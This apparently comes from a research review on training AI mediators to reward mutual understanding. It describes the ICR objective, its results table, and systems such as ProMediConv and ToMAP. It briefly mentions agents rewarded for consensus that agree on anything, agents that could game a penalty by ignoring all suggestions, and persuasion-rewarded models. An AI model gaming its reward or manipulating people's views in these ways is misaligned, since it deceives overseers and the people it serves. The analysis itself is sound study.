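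Simulated learners can also be used to predict how much people will learn. *SLATE* (2026) had people and AI models learn from material that three AI systems had prepared. Both groups learned most from Claude Opus 4.7, less from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and on average got worse with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The result is promising, but there were only ten people per system, and two rankings of three systems will match by chance one time in six. It also shows only that the models could compare whole systems. Training a mediator requires identifying which of its own conversations worked, and those may differ much less than whole systems do.

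As a safeguard, the developer can keep testing real pairs during training. If predicted understanding rises but measured understanding doesn't, the developer should stop and retrain the predictor. Each round of testing requires another batch of questionnaires, and a delayed test would add weeks to each round.

### The Interruptible Collaborative Roleplayer

The most relevant working system is the Interruptible Collaborative Roleplayer (ICR), which Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025) introduce in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*. It is meant to train AI agents to build common ground by using their partners' good suggestions and ignoring the bad ones, but it rewards neither agreement nor understanding.

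One of their tasks is a logic puzzle with four cards showing U, S, 8 and 9. The group has to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is to turn over the U and the 9. A second agent makes suggestions and may propose turning over the 8, which sounds sensible but can't disprove the rule. A good collaborator should listen to the suggestion and reject it.

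ICR's objective has three parts:

score = success at the task − λ_H × (distance from a reference model) − λ_I × (distance from the agent's own counterfactual behaviour)

The last part is the counterfactual invariance term. The system calculates how likely the agent would have been to give the same reply after a warning that the suggestion definitely won't help, and penalizes larger differences more. For example, an agent might choose the 9 with probability 0.9 normally and 0.6 after the warning. The distance between the two distributions is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. If the warning makes no difference, the distance is zero. The idea is that an agent with a sound reason for its choice should make the same choice either way.

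In the second task, agents use a balance scale to work out the weights of coloured blocks. The table shows results from 100 conversations per task. The blocks score combines how many facts the agents established with how many were correct, out of a possible 37. "New solutions" counts the kinds of answer that came up during the card conversations but that nobody had proposed at the start.

| Training method | Blocks score | Card accuracy | New solutions |
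|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating GPT-4o | 5.97 | 0.71 | −0.13 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (PPO) | 7.37 | 0.81 | 2.94 |
| Learning from preferences (DPO) | 9.56 | 0.82 | 2.80 |
| ICR | 14.06 | 0.88 | 3.35 |

An agent could avoid the penalty by ignoring every suggestion, but ICR's agents don't seem to have done so. When the researchers hid the suggestions in a smaller test, the blocks score fell to 7.23. Of the penalty strengths (λ_I) they tried on the card task, 0.2 worked best, while 0.01 had too little effect and 1.0 made agents put consistency ahead of solving the puzzle.

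In the 2025 results, a pair of GPT-4o agents scored slightly higher than ICR's agents on both blocks (15.23) and card accuracy (0.91). ICR's results were still impressive for a model with only 8 billion parameters, but they don't quite support the claim in Nath's doctoral dissertation, *The Generative Friction Trilogy* (2026), that ICR's agents outperform frontier models.

Nath and Krishnaswamy deliberately left common ground out of the reward. In early experiments, they found that rewarding agents for consensus often made their answers less accurate. This finding supports the worry that agents will agree on anything if they are rewarded for agreeing, but it comes from a footnote that gives no detailed results.

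ICR doesn't measure mutual understanding, because no agent has to say what another believes. Its experiments also involved only AI models. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (2025), from the same line of research, defines common ground as the beliefs that people share and treats contradictory beliefs as something to resolve. Resolving contradictions suits a puzzle with a right answer, but Ann and Ben may have good reasons to go on disagreeing.

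The counterfactual term is also a poor fit because it makes the trained agent harder to mislead, whereas a mediator's objective has to protect the people the mediator talks to. A developer could try reversing the term by comparing what the mediator normally says with what it would say after a notice that Ann's and Ben's opinions can't change during the session. This would penalize tactics that make sense only as a way of changing their minds. Nobody seems to have tested this. The penalty would be zero for a mediator that argues for one side out of habit, because it would do so with or without the notice.

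### What developers reward instead

Other systems that sound similar don't reward mutual understanding. *ProMediConv* (2026) trains a mediator on simulated legal disputes, but an AI model scores it on whether the mediation succeeds. *ToMAP* (2025) trains a model to consider what its opponent is thinking, but rewards it for how far the opponent's agreement shifts. A system's own understanding of people can serve persuasion just as well as mediation.

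Tutoring comes closer, since its goal is to increase the learner's knowledge. But Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used only simulated students, and acknowledge that measuring learning properly would require a delayed test. *TeachLM* (2025) was trained to imitate real tutoring conversations, and its developers planned to train it on human feedback later. Northcutt and colleagues measured real learning but used the results only to compare tutors. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) rewarded a language model for communicating successfully. When the researchers started with an untrained model, the reward never rose and the output turned into nonsense, so a developer would want to start with a model that can already hold a conversation.

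The persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues showed that a reward model can learn from before-and-after measurements at scale. To reward understanding, a developer could collect the same kind of data but ask people to guess a partner's answers. Each conversation would then need a real partner who had answered the questions first. One Ben could be the partner for hundreds of Anns, but the mediator would then learn to teach in only one direction.
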